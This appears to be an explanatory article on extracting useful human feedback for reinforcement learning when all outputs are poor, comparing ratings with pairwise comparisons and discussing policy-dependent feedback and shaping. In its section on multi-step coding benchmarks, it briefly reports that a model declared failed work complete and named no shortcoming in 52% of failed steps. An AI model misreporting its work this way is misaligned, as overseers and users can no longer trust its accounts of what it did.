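# Extracting useful human feedback when every model output is poor

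## What does it mean for every output to be poor?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of their *outputs*, such as answers, essays, programs or clips of behaviour. Developers use these methods when nobody can write a formula for success but people can tell better work from worse. The methods learn from differences between judgments, which is a problem early in training and on very hard tasks, where every output may be bad and may receive the same lowest mark.

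Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a program that turns a clinic's appointment requests into a weekly timetable. Six of the programs crash on starting. The other two print a timetable, but each puts one doctor in two rooms at the same hour. A person marks every program from 1 to 5, where 1 means the clinic could not use it, and correctly gives all eight a 1. The person could see that two programs were much closer to working, but the identical marks don't record this. Comparing the programs two at a time would have produced 28 judgments, 12 of them between a program that runs and one that crashes.

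### From judgments to training

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop. Developers sample outputs from the policy and show some of them to a person. They fit a second model to the person's judgments, use that model's scores to adjust the policy, and sample again. Earlier judgments therefore shape the outputs that people judge later. If the first round of judgments contains nothing usable, the second starts with much the same policy and probably much the same failures.

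People can give feedback as ratings or comparisons. A *rating* judges one output on a fixed scale, such as thumbs up or down, or 1 to 5. A *comparison* judges which of two or more outputs is better, and it leaves open whether any of them is good. In an example from *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models, an annotator rates a sentence about Paris being the capital of France 4 out of 5. The annotator also prefers a fuller answer with a date and a landmark to the bare answer "Paris". According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each comparison to a *chosen* and a *rejected* response, trains on those, and keeps the ratings separate. Some comparison scales allow "about the same", but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint and forced a preference. Forcing a preference matters more when all outputs are bad, because a person who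 sees no difference between two failures has to invent one.

People or stronger models can also supply a *demonstration*, an example of the desired output. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate such examples, so it requires a person or model that can produce good work. Judging work is often easier. Lambert argues that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write the better one. This is much of the reason for hoping that feedback on bad outputs can be useful.

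The *floor* of a rating scale is its lowest point, and ratings are at the floor when nearly all outputs receive it, as the eight timetable programs did. Comparisons have no such lowest point. To turn them into numbers, developers usually suppose that each output has a *latent quality*, an unobserved number that explains the judgments it receives. The standard rule, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance of preferring output A to output B depend on their latent qualities *q* as follows:

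P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*q*(B) − *q*(A)))

If output A has a latent quality of −3 and output B has −5, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The same is true for qualities of 5 and 3, because the formula depends only on the gap. Under this model, two bad outputs can yield as clear a preference as two good ones if judges notice the gap, but whether they do is an empirical question.

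Developers train a *reward model* on human judgments to predict how good an output is. When the judgments are comparisons, they adjust the model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula above. It can then score outputs that no person has seen. *Preference optimization* is training that makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this without a separate reward model. In mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. When every solution is wrong, this method produces no pairs, and a judge has to decide which solutions are less wrong.

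When a reward model or an automatic check supplies scores, the direction and size of each update depend on the *advantage*, which is how much better an output scored than the policy's usual result. Suppose one of eight attempts scores 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has one of −0.125, and training makes the success more likely. If all eight score 0, every advantage measured against their average is zero, and group-relative training stalls because it compares attempts only with one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Kaufmann and colleagues note that an older method called COACH treated people's marks as advantages, so that a mark describes how an action compares with what the learner currently does.

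### Three situations

An untrained learner acts at random. The generic procedure in Kaufmann and colleagues starts with a store of randomly generated behaviour, from which the person receives the first clips to compare. A simulated robot at this stage twitches and falls over. It has no skill worth preserving, and its clips may look much alike, but even a slight preference for the clip in which it stays upright a little longer can shift the policy toward new behaviour. Work on robot control and games made this the classic setting. Language models seldom start here, because they have learned from a great deal of text before anyone judges their answers.

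A competent model can also face a task that is too hard for it, though in 2026 such tasks are hard to find for leading systems. Frontier models solve about 99% of the 642 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), as judged by automatic tests. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, created harder tasks by making the work longer. Each of their 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests on one codebase, and each request after the first starts from the code the model left. Automatic checks grade each step, and a run counts as solved only if it passes all of them. Nine frontier models attempted every task four times. On 38 of the tasks, every attempt failed, so all 1,368 attempts at them got the same final mark.

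Those attempts are far better than random behavior. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved its task in 18.5% of runs but passed 56.8% of individual steps. If the solved tasks were of about average length, its failed runs still passed roughly half their steps. Some failures were subtle. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every test it could see but sized one class of elements wrongly, which the hidden tests exposed. Developers need an outside judge to sort such attempts, because in 52% of failed steps the model reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming.

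Which tasks are too hard depends on the model, and changes within months. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had trained human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept AI work on real freelance projects, from architecture to animation. In October 2025 the best system's work was acceptable on only 2.5% of projects, so nearly all ratings were rejections. A 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, again by human judgment. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports from Anthropic's comparison that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November. For that model, the same projects now produce plenty of both acceptances and rejections to learn from. Small models still almost always fail at tasks that larger ones routinely complete, and *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection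 Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) picks software tasks on which a four-billion-parameter model had failed all 64 attempts.

Sometimes the poor outputs come from a different model than the one being trained. A developer may collect answers from a weak model because they are cheap, without expecting them to be good, then pair better answers with worse ones and train a stronger model on the pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer would teach the stronger model to imitate weak work, so any value in a pair must come from the difference between its two answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that such learning can succeed even when the chosen response is weak. Here the *quality gap*, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, matters more than the quality of either. Unlike the stronger model in this case, an untrained robot or an overstretched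 coding model has the further problem of having to produce the next batch of outputs itself.

### Poor or indistinguishable

A batch of outputs is *poor* if the latent quality of every output is well below what a user would accept. It is *indistinguishable* if the latent qualities are close together, whether high or low, so that a judge has no ground for preferring one output to another. The eight timetable programs were all poor, but a judge could easily have picked a winner in the 12 of 28 pairs where one program ran and the other crashed. In the other 16 pairs, both programs crashed or both ran, and they may have been indistinguishable.

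Mazeika and colleagues had human evaluators make both kinds of judgment on the same work. Besides judging whether deliverables were acceptable, evaluators compared two AI deliverables for the same project and said which was closer to something a client would accept, or that they were equally close. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo scores, which express latent quality on a different scale, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds. The strongest agent scored 509 and the weakest 411, compared with 1,000 for the human professionals. The 98-point gap means the strongest agent should win about 64% of its pairings with the weakest. The two agents' acceptance rates were 2.5% and 0.8%, respectively. The agents differed measurably from one another even though all were far below the professionals.

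Evaluators in that study agreed 94.4% of the time on acceptance, but this doesn't show that their ratings of poor work were reliable. Two people who each rejected 97% of the deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because rejection is so common. On the three-way comparison, evaluators agreed only 56.9% of the time, where chance would give 33%, but the probability that they favoured opposite deliverables was just 5.9%. Most of the disagreement was over whether there was any difference, as one would expect if some pairs were nearly indistinguishable and others were poor but distinguishable.

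In one project from the 2026 update, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier models' rings but says no client would accept it, partly because of its crude prongs. Judgments of closeness and of acceptability can also go wrong separately. The Center built an AI judge for these projects and tuned it on older models. On two newer models, the judge accepted more than twice the share of work that human evaluators did, but its ranking of the models was still close to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

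In other kinds of work, automatic measures also show that some failures are worse than others. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models failed 144 of 150 attempts at maze puzzles, and the median attempt got no closer than 47.5 moves from the goal. Even on mazes that none of them solved, the models differed in their measured progress towards the goal. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) describes a finance agent that had no task accepted at the first attempt. On the median task, it failed 6.3 automatic checks per session over its first five sessions and 2.6 over the last five before acceptance. A record of only which sessions were accepted or rejected would not show this improvement.

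Failed outputs may also be very close to success. *FACET* (2026), which covers command-line tasks, finds that failed attempts often build the main thing requested but miss a small requirement, such as the value of one field. An all-or-nothing check gives such an attempt the same zero as one that achieved almost nothing. Some training methods already use the differences between failed attempts. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) ranks failed attempts at the same task by a quality score, then has a language model compare the best and worst of them and write down what to avoid next time.

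It is harder to establish that outputs are truly indistinguishable, because identical scores can have several causes. On the hardest task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), an addition to a compiler, all seven models average between 2.3% and 2.7%. Their programs may be about equally useless, or they may differ in ways that the benchmark's scoring ignores. The robot competition entry in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) is a clearer example of scoring that can hide differences. The robot had to attach a camera to a tripod and assemble cabinet doors. It scored zero on all eight instances its developers tested, with or without help from an AI supervisor, and the competition gives no credit for a part that is almost attached. A person watching the recordings might well rank the attempts by how close the camera came to the tripod. If the camera never came near the tripod in any attempt, a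 finer scale would not help, and the developers would need different attempts or an easier version of the task.

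## Why do ratings lose information near the bottom of the scale?

The lowest mark on a rating scale covers every output below some level of quality, which is why the eight timetable programs all got a 1. We can calculate how much information is lost this way using a simple model from test theory, the statistics of exams and questionnaires.

### What one judgment reveals

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Suppose a judge forms an impression of an output's latent quality *q*, with some random error, and gives a thumbs up when the impression is above a fixed threshold *t*. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, the chance of a thumbs up is

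*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*t* − *q*))

An output exactly at the threshold gets a thumbs up half the time. An output 2 units above the threshold gets one 88% of the time, and an output 4 units below gets one 1.8% of the time.

*Fisher information* measures how sharply one observation locates an unknown number. To find it for a rating, take the logarithm of the probability of each verdict and work out how fast it changes as *q* changes. That rate is 1 − *p* for a thumbs up and −*p* for a thumbs down. Then square each rate and average over the two verdicts:

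information = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The total information from independent judgments is the sum of the information from each, and the standard error of the resulting estimate is roughly one over the square root of that total. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026) applies the same rule to questions about Parkinson's disease.

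*p*(1 − *p*) peaks at 0.25, when the output is at the threshold and a thumbs up and a thumbs down are equally likely. It falls to 0.0177, about a fourteenth of the peak, at 4 units below the threshold, and to 0.0066 at 5 units below. Each further unit reduces it by a factor of about 2.7. The same happens at the top, where excellent outputs all get a thumbs up, but early in training the outputs are near the bottom.

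In a comparison, the rater judges an output against another output instead of a threshold. If π is the chance of preferring A to B under the Bradley-Terry model, the same derivation gives π(1 − π) as the information about the gap in quality between the two outputs. Since π depends only on this gap, a pair with qualities of −4 and −5 yields 0.197 per comparison, the same as any other pair 1 unit apart.

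Reward models trained on comparisons also have this property. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound on the error of such a model when the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. The bound depends on the differences between the features of the compared outputs, so adding the same amount to the quality of every output would not change it.

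Comparisons also lose information, but they do so when two outputs differ greatly in quality. If the outputs are 5 units apart, the better one wins more than 99% of the time and the information about the size of the gap falls to 0.0066. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which is about choosing pairs for judges to compare, therefore favours pairs whose outcome is not close to certain. Comparing two outputs that are far apart still shows which is better, while giving both a thumbs down does not.

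### One pair of outputs, rated and compared

Suppose two bad essays have latent qualities of −4 and −5, and the threshold for a thumbs-up is 0. A developer wants to estimate the gap in quality between the essays with a standard error of 0.5. The true gap of 1 is then two standard errors from zero, so the estimate would put the essays in the wrong order only about 2% of the time.

With ratings, the developer estimates each essay's quality separately and subtracts, and the two errors add. If each essay receives *m* ratings, the variance of the estimated gap is

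(1/0.0177 + 1/0.0066) / *m* ≈ 207 / *m*

A standard error of 0.5 means a variance of 0.25, so *m* has to be about 828, for a total of roughly 1,660 ratings. Giving the worse essay a larger share of them would reduce the total only to about 1,570. With comparisons, the variance after *m* judgments is 1/(0.197*m*), or about 5.1/*m*, so 20 comparisons are enough.

Now move both essays up until their qualities are 0.5 and −0.5, on either side of the threshold. The gap is still 1, so the developer still needs 20 comparisons. But each rating now carries 0.235 units of information and about 68 ratings will do. Ratings start out at a disadvantage of about 3 to 1, because each covers one essay and the developer has to combine two uncertain estimates. Near the bottom the disadvantage grows to about 80 to 1, and the whole of that increase comes from the position of the threshold. (These are large-sample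 formulas, so for 20 comparisons they are only a fair approximation.)

The 1,660 ratings would contain only about 20 thumbs up, some 15 for the better essay and 5 or 6 for the worse. Neither essay deserves a thumbs up, so the developer is comparing them by how often the judge mistakenly gives each one. If the errors in the judge's impressions were twice as large, these mistakes would be more common, and about 760 ratings would be enough to tell the essays apart. If the judge never made such a mistake, there would be no thumbs up, and no number of ratings would separate the two essays.

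*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyses that error-free case mathematically. In its model, all raters agree on the order of the items, but each has a private threshold, so some are lenient and some strict. Ratings can distinguish two items only if some rater's threshold lies between them. The number of raters needed to rank *n* items almost perfectly then grows as *n*², while the number of comparisons needed to sort them grows as *n* log *n*. Ignoring constant factors, 100 items would need 10,000 raters or about 660 comparisons.

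Their formula also contains a penalty for raters whose thresholds are in the wrong place. The penalty equals 1 if the thresholds are distributed like the items, and it can grow without limit when items lie where few raters have a threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the range but all the items fall in its lowest tenth, the penalty is about 10, so a developer needs about ten times as many raters for the same accuracy. Lenient raters are especially useful when all the work is bad, because their thresholds are the ones that might fall between two failures.

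### Scales with more grades

A 1-to-5 scale has four thresholds instead of one. Test theorists usually describe it with the *graded response model*, which Samejima introduced in 1969. As *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) explains, one can think of the judge as forming a single noisy impression and reporting how many of the ordered thresholds it passes. Each threshold on its own behaves like a thumbs-up rating:

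P(grade *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(*t*ₖ − *q*))

The chance of getting exactly grade *k* is the chance of *k* or higher minus the chance of *k* + 1 or higher. If we write *S*ₖ for the chance of grade *k* or higher, with *S*₁ = 1 and *S*₆ = 0, the information in one rating is

information = Σ (*S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₊₁)(1 − *S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₊₁)²

where the sum runs over the five grades. With two grades and a single threshold, the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*).

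With the four thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the essay of quality −4 gets a 1 about 92% of the time, and the essay of quality −5 about 97% of the time. Estimating the gap between them to the same precision takes about 395 ratings. That is far fewer than with thumbs up or down, mostly because the lowest threshold is closer to the essays, but it's still almost twenty times the number of comparisons needed.

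Suppose the developer adds four grades at the bottom, with thresholds at −5.5, −4.5, −3.5 and −2.5. The number of ratings needed falls from 395 to about 51, although the essays are the same and the judge sees them no more clearly, so the floor is a property of the scale. A thumbs-up rating also improves if its single threshold moves to −4.5, between the two essays, where 68 ratings are enough again. For the timetable programs, this would mean asking whether the program starts at all instead of whether the clinic could use it. Similarly, an examiner whose class of beginners all score zero on a final-year paper can add easier questions.

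| Form of judgment | Needed for qualities −4 and −5 | Needed for qualities 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, threshold at 0 | 1,660 | 68 |
| Five grades, thresholds from −1.5 to 1.5 | 395 | 50 |
| Nine grades, thresholds from −5.5 to 1.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Comparison | 20 | 20 |
| Comparison with twice the noise | 68 | 68 |

Adding even more grades helps very little. As the grades over the whole range get finer, the information in one rating approaches 1/3, and the developer would still need 48 ratings.

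The model also assumes that judges use every grade and use them consistently. In a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of simulated agents' behaviour, and some participants gave certain grades to only one clip. A developer who adds grades at the bottom can't assume that people will spread bad outputs across them.

### What the calculation assumes

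Three assumptions in the example favour comparisons, and all of them can fail.

In the example, a comparison is as noisy as a rating. This understates the noise if a judge compares two essays by forming a separate impression of each, because both impressions contain errors. The combined noise is then about 1.4 times as large, and the developer needs about 36 comparisons instead of 20. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a general formula in which a multiplier β represents how much of the true gap is reflected in the judge's choice. The information in one comparison becomes β²π(1 − π), with π now calculated from β times the gap. If the noise doubles, β is 1/2 and the developer needs 68 comparisons instead of 20.

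If comparisons are twice as noisy as ratings, the developer needs 68 of them. That equals the number of thumbs-up ratings needed for the pair near the threshold, so comparisons have no advantage for ordinary outputs. For the pair near the bottom, thumbs-up ratings still require 24 times as many judgments as comparisons, and comparisons would have to be about ten times as noisy as ratings before the two formats required the same number. The nine-grade scale, however, requires only 51 ratings, fewer than the 68 comparisons needed with doubled noise.

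The example also assumes that judges remain equally good at comparing outputs as quality falls. People may find it harder to compare two incoherent essays than two competent ones, and the comparisons themselves may not reveal this. When judges split evenly on a pair, the essays may be equally good, or they may differ in a way the judges failed to notice. In Xing's model, the choices depend on β multiplied by the gap, so collecting more of them doesn't separate the two explanations.

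The multiplier β, which sets how steeply a person's choices depend on the true gap, can vary a lot between people. It varied sixfold in Xing's reanalysis of 31,854 choices by 25 people, who picked which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Information grows with the square of β, so when two items are nearly equal, one judgment from the sharpest participant gives about as much information as 36 from the least sharp. The task was purely visual, and the spread could be larger or smaller for judgments of essays or programs.

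Finally, the example counts judgments as if each took the same time, but a comparison requires the judge to look at two outputs. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants supervised simulated agents by both methods and gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The paper reports that each comparison took 62% more time. At that rate, 20 comparisons take as long as about 33 ratings. If comparisons are also twice as noisy, 68 are needed, which take as long as 110 ratings. Thumbs-up ratings are then faster near the threshold, where 68 are enough, but at the bottom they still take about 15 times as long as comparisons. Such differences in time are one reason to combine the two formats, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) does.

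### When scoring beats comparing

People's scores for two items may contain less information than their direct comparison of the two, even though we can work out a comparison from scores but can't recover scores from a comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that scores would contain at least as much information if people compared two things by first scoring each in their heads, but people seem to do something else.

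The evidence comes from seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to give items numbers or to compare them directly, then converted the numbers into comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives revised figures. When workers judged the areas of circles, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 17% of those derived from numbers. For the pitch of piano notes, the rates were 20% and 29%. Direct comparison did better on six of the seven tasks. The exception was rating advertising taglines, which had no right answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. None of the tasks involved AI outputs or especially bad work.

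Workers also finished the comparison version of every task sooner. This may not contradict the timings from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, because the comparison version presented the same items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers gave half as many answers, and each comparison took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a numerical estimate. Typing an estimate also takes more thought than choosing among a few grades. Neither result establishes how long people need to compare two long essays or two programs.

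The theoretical part of this work compares the error from numeric scores with the error from comparisons, for a fixed number of judgments. Suppose judges provide *n* judgments spread evenly over *d* items. If their numeric scores have noise with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is σ_c²*d*/*n*. For comparisons with noise σ, it is σ²*d*/*n* times a factor that depends on the noise and on how widely the items' qualities are spread. Both errors are proportional to *d*/*n*, so collecting more data doesn't change which format has the smaller error, provided there is enough data for the formulas to apply.

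How many more ratings than comparisons a developer needs depends on the batch size. If each judgment carries the same information, a developer with two outputs needs four times as many ratings as comparisons. In a large batch with comparisons spread over all the pairs, the ratio falls to about two, because each rating helps to place an output against all the others.

The theory doesn't determine exactly how noisy scores must be before comparisons become the better choice. With the constants in the 2014 paper, comparisons are certain to be more accurate only if scores are at least nine times as noisy, and scores are certain to be more accurate only if their noise is under 1.5% of that of comparisons. Nearly every practical case lies in between, so Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgments in both formats on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing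 a format. Their own data fit this advice. When they pooled the answers of five workers at a time, scores and comparisons recovered the number of spelling mistakes in a text about equally well, with squared errors of 0.350 and 0.358, and the two formats had been about equally noisy on that task. On distances between cities, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores.

This theory overstates how informative ratings are near the bottom of a real scale. It treats a score as the true quality plus noise, with no lowest value, so a score is as informative about a terrible item as about a good one. That fits a worker who estimates a distance and can type any number, but not a judge who has to use a scale from 1 to 5 and has already given a 1 to something better, because the judge can't score the worse item any lower.

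Raters also use scales differently, so one reviewer's 7 may be another's 4. A common response is to discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that this loses usable information, even if all we know about each reviewer's scale is that better items get higher scores.

Wang and Shah's basic case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item chosen at random. Rankings are no better than guessing here, because neither reviewer has seen both items. Always choosing the item with the higher score may be no better either, since one reviewer may be more generous. Their rule chooses the higher-scored item with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the difference between the scores. This rule is right more than half the time, whatever the reviewers' scales.

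Suppose a strict reviewer would give the better item 0.4 and the worse one 0.1, while a generous reviewer would give them 1.0 and 0.8. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.0 and 0.1, and the higher score is correct. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and the higher score is wrong. The gap is larger when the higher score is correct, so the rule is more likely to pick the higher score in that case. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, the rule is right about 55% of the time in this example. The gain over guessing is small, but rankings alone would give none. Wang and Shah also extended the result to reviewers who each score two items from a larger set. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores beats any method that uses only the rankings.

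Ratings therefore have an advantage when each person sees only one output, or when few pairs of outputs share a judge. Scores that show how strong a preference is may also help in training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained with such feedback did better on benchmarks of people's preferences. However, Wang and Shah add the condition that each reviewer's scores must agree with that reviewer's own ranking of the items. They expect this to hold for careful work such as reviewing scientific papers, but not for quick online tasks, where comparisons are often easier and faster.

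Their proof also requires every reviewer's scale to be strictly increasing, so that a better item always gets a higher score. A judge who gives every failed output a 1 breaks that requirement. The difference between the scores of any two failures is then zero, and the rule does no better than a coin toss.

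## Do people rate against a fixed standard?

The calculations above assumed that the rater's threshold was fixed, so two essays far below it almost always got the same mark. People may instead adjust their threshold to the work they are judging, as a piano teacher does when praising a beginner for playing that would be disappointing from an advanced student. If raters lower their threshold when all the work is bad, their marks keep some of the information that would be lost with a fixed threshold.

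In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines rating a system's actions. He finds that his ratings would depend on what the system can do and what else it could have done, and that he often lacks an absolute sense of how good an option is. He concludes that comparisons are more promising than scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad. His evidence is introspection, but an experiment has also addressed the question.

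### The same step, praised and punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding, through doing nothing at 0, to praise and treats.

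The marks had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had scripted its behaviour. It crossed the grid three times. On the first two crossings, one group saw it walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a detour that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and a third saw it take the shortest safe route. On the third crossing, every group saw the detour. The researchers had also told each group that its dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and shown examples. They then compared the groups' marks for the first step of the third crossing.

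| Dog's first two crossings | Mean mark for the same step | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward this step when it improved on what the dog had done before and to punish it otherwise, whereas raters with a fixed standard would have given it about the same mark in all three groups. The first group differed clearly from each of the others, while the other two did not differ significantly. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Fatigue could also explain that result, but it doesn't explain why one group praised the same step that another punished.

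The effect varied widely among participants. The first group's mean was well below its median, which suggests that some participants punished the improved dog quite hard. All the participants knew the dog's history, whereas someone who grades single answers from an unidentified model may have only the other answers in the batch as a guide to what the model can do.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three patterns in this kind of feedback, all of which behaviour analysts teach to trainers. In *differential feedback*, the size of the mark depends on how much the behaviour has improved or worsened. With *diminishing returns*, praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it. In *policy shaping*, the trainer praises a flawed action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. The dog experiment mainly tested policy shaping.

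### Feedback as an advantage

All three patterns follow if people's marks measure the advantage of an action over the policy's usual behaviour:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its current policy. *V*(*s*) is the average of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the possible actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one in that situation.

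Suppose the dog's first step has a value of 0 if it leads through the green squares, 6 if it begins the detour and 10 if it begins the shortest safe route. If the dog walks through the green squares 90% of the time and takes the detour 10% of the time, its average is 0.6. The detour's advantage is 5.4 and the shortest route's would be 9.4, so a larger improvement gets a higher mark. Once the dog always takes the detour, the average is 6 and the detour's advantage is zero. If the dog later takes the shortest route 90% of the time and the detour 10%, the average is 9.6 and the detour's advantage is −3.6.

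The experiment only partly fits this model. Under the model, people whose dog had always taken the detour would have rated another detour about 0, but their average rating was −18.3. They seem to have combined a moving standard with a fixed one, since the instructions specified the fastest safe route and the dog still wasn't taking it.

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage model into the COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In ordinary actor-critic methods, a component called the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, a person's marks replace the critic. After the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives the mark *f*, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

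Δθ = α *f* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the step size. A positive mark makes the action more likely, a negative mark makes it less likely, and a mark of 0 changes nothing.

For the policy to reach a local optimum, the marks don't have to equal the advantage exactly. On average, they only have to equal *Q*(*s*, *a*) minus some amount *v*(*s*) that is the same for every action in that situation. This amount cancels out of the average update, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1:

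Σ π(*a* | *s*) *v*(*s*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) = *v*(*s*) ∇ Σ π(*a* | *s*) = *v*(*s*) ∇ 1 = 0

A trainer can become stricter as the learner improves without changing the average direction of learning, as long as the added strictness applies equally to every action.

One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks. Its agents learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback.

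TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone published in 2009, fits a model that predicts the person's mark for each action in each situation, and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted mark. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that this treats a mark as a judgment against a fixed ideal, so the mark should not depend on what the learner currently does. If a trainer's praise fades because the learner has mastered an action, the model will predict lower marks for that action, as if it had become worse.

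MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on the robot. The trainer first taught it to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one large mark. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave one reward. That reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so the predicted mark for staying fell below the one for driving, and the robot drove forward. By contrast, under COACH any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

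TAMER succeeded on only three of the five robot behaviours, but the comparison favoured COACH because the trainer, a co-author, deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, and TAMER isn't designed for fading praise. Zhang and colleagues summarise tests with computer-generated feedback in which each algorithm's convergence depended critically on receiving the kind of feedback it assumed. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original COACH can settle on a worse policy when the marks are immediate rewards and later rewards count for less. It also proves that a modified version converges when the marks are such rewards, advantages, or records of agreement with a target policy.

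According to Zhang and colleagues, some human trainers mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, others mostly punish, and some rarely respond. Trainers also changed what they meant by silence when researchers told them how the learner would interpret it. A developer can therefore influence which standard raters use, but can't assume that uninstructed raters all use the same one.

### Shaping and percentile schedules

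Psychologists deliberately moved the standard long before anyone trained AI systems this way. In *shaping*, a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human feedback on a learner's behaviour as shaping in this original sense. In *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, rats learned through shaping to poke their noses into a particular hole in two sessions. A trainer might first reward a rat for facing the hole, then only for approaching it, and then only for touching it. If the trainer waited for a complete nose poke, the rat might earn nothing for a long time.

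Shaping by hand depends on the trainer's sense of when to demand more. A *percentile schedule* replaces that judgment with a rule. It is a kind of schedule of reinforcement, a rule that links an animal's responses to its rewards. *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* traces such schedules to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A percentile schedule rewards a response if it beats a set share of the learner's recent ones. To reward a fraction *w* of responses, the experimenter ranks the last *m* from worst to best and rewards the next one if it beats the response in position

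*k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − *w*)

The rule works because a new response can fall in any of *m* + 1 places in the ordering of the last *m* responses. If behaviour isn't changing and there are no ties, each place is equally likely, and a fraction *w* of them lie above position *k*.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to stay upright for 30 seconds. Its last nine attempts lasted 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 seconds, so all of them fail against the 30-second goal. To reward 30% of attempts, the experimenter sets *k* to 10 × 0.7 = 7. The next attempt then has to beat 0.9 seconds, and one of 1.0 seconds earns a reward. Later, the last nine attempts lasted 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 seconds. The next attempt now has to beat 10 seconds, so one of 8 seconds earns nothing.

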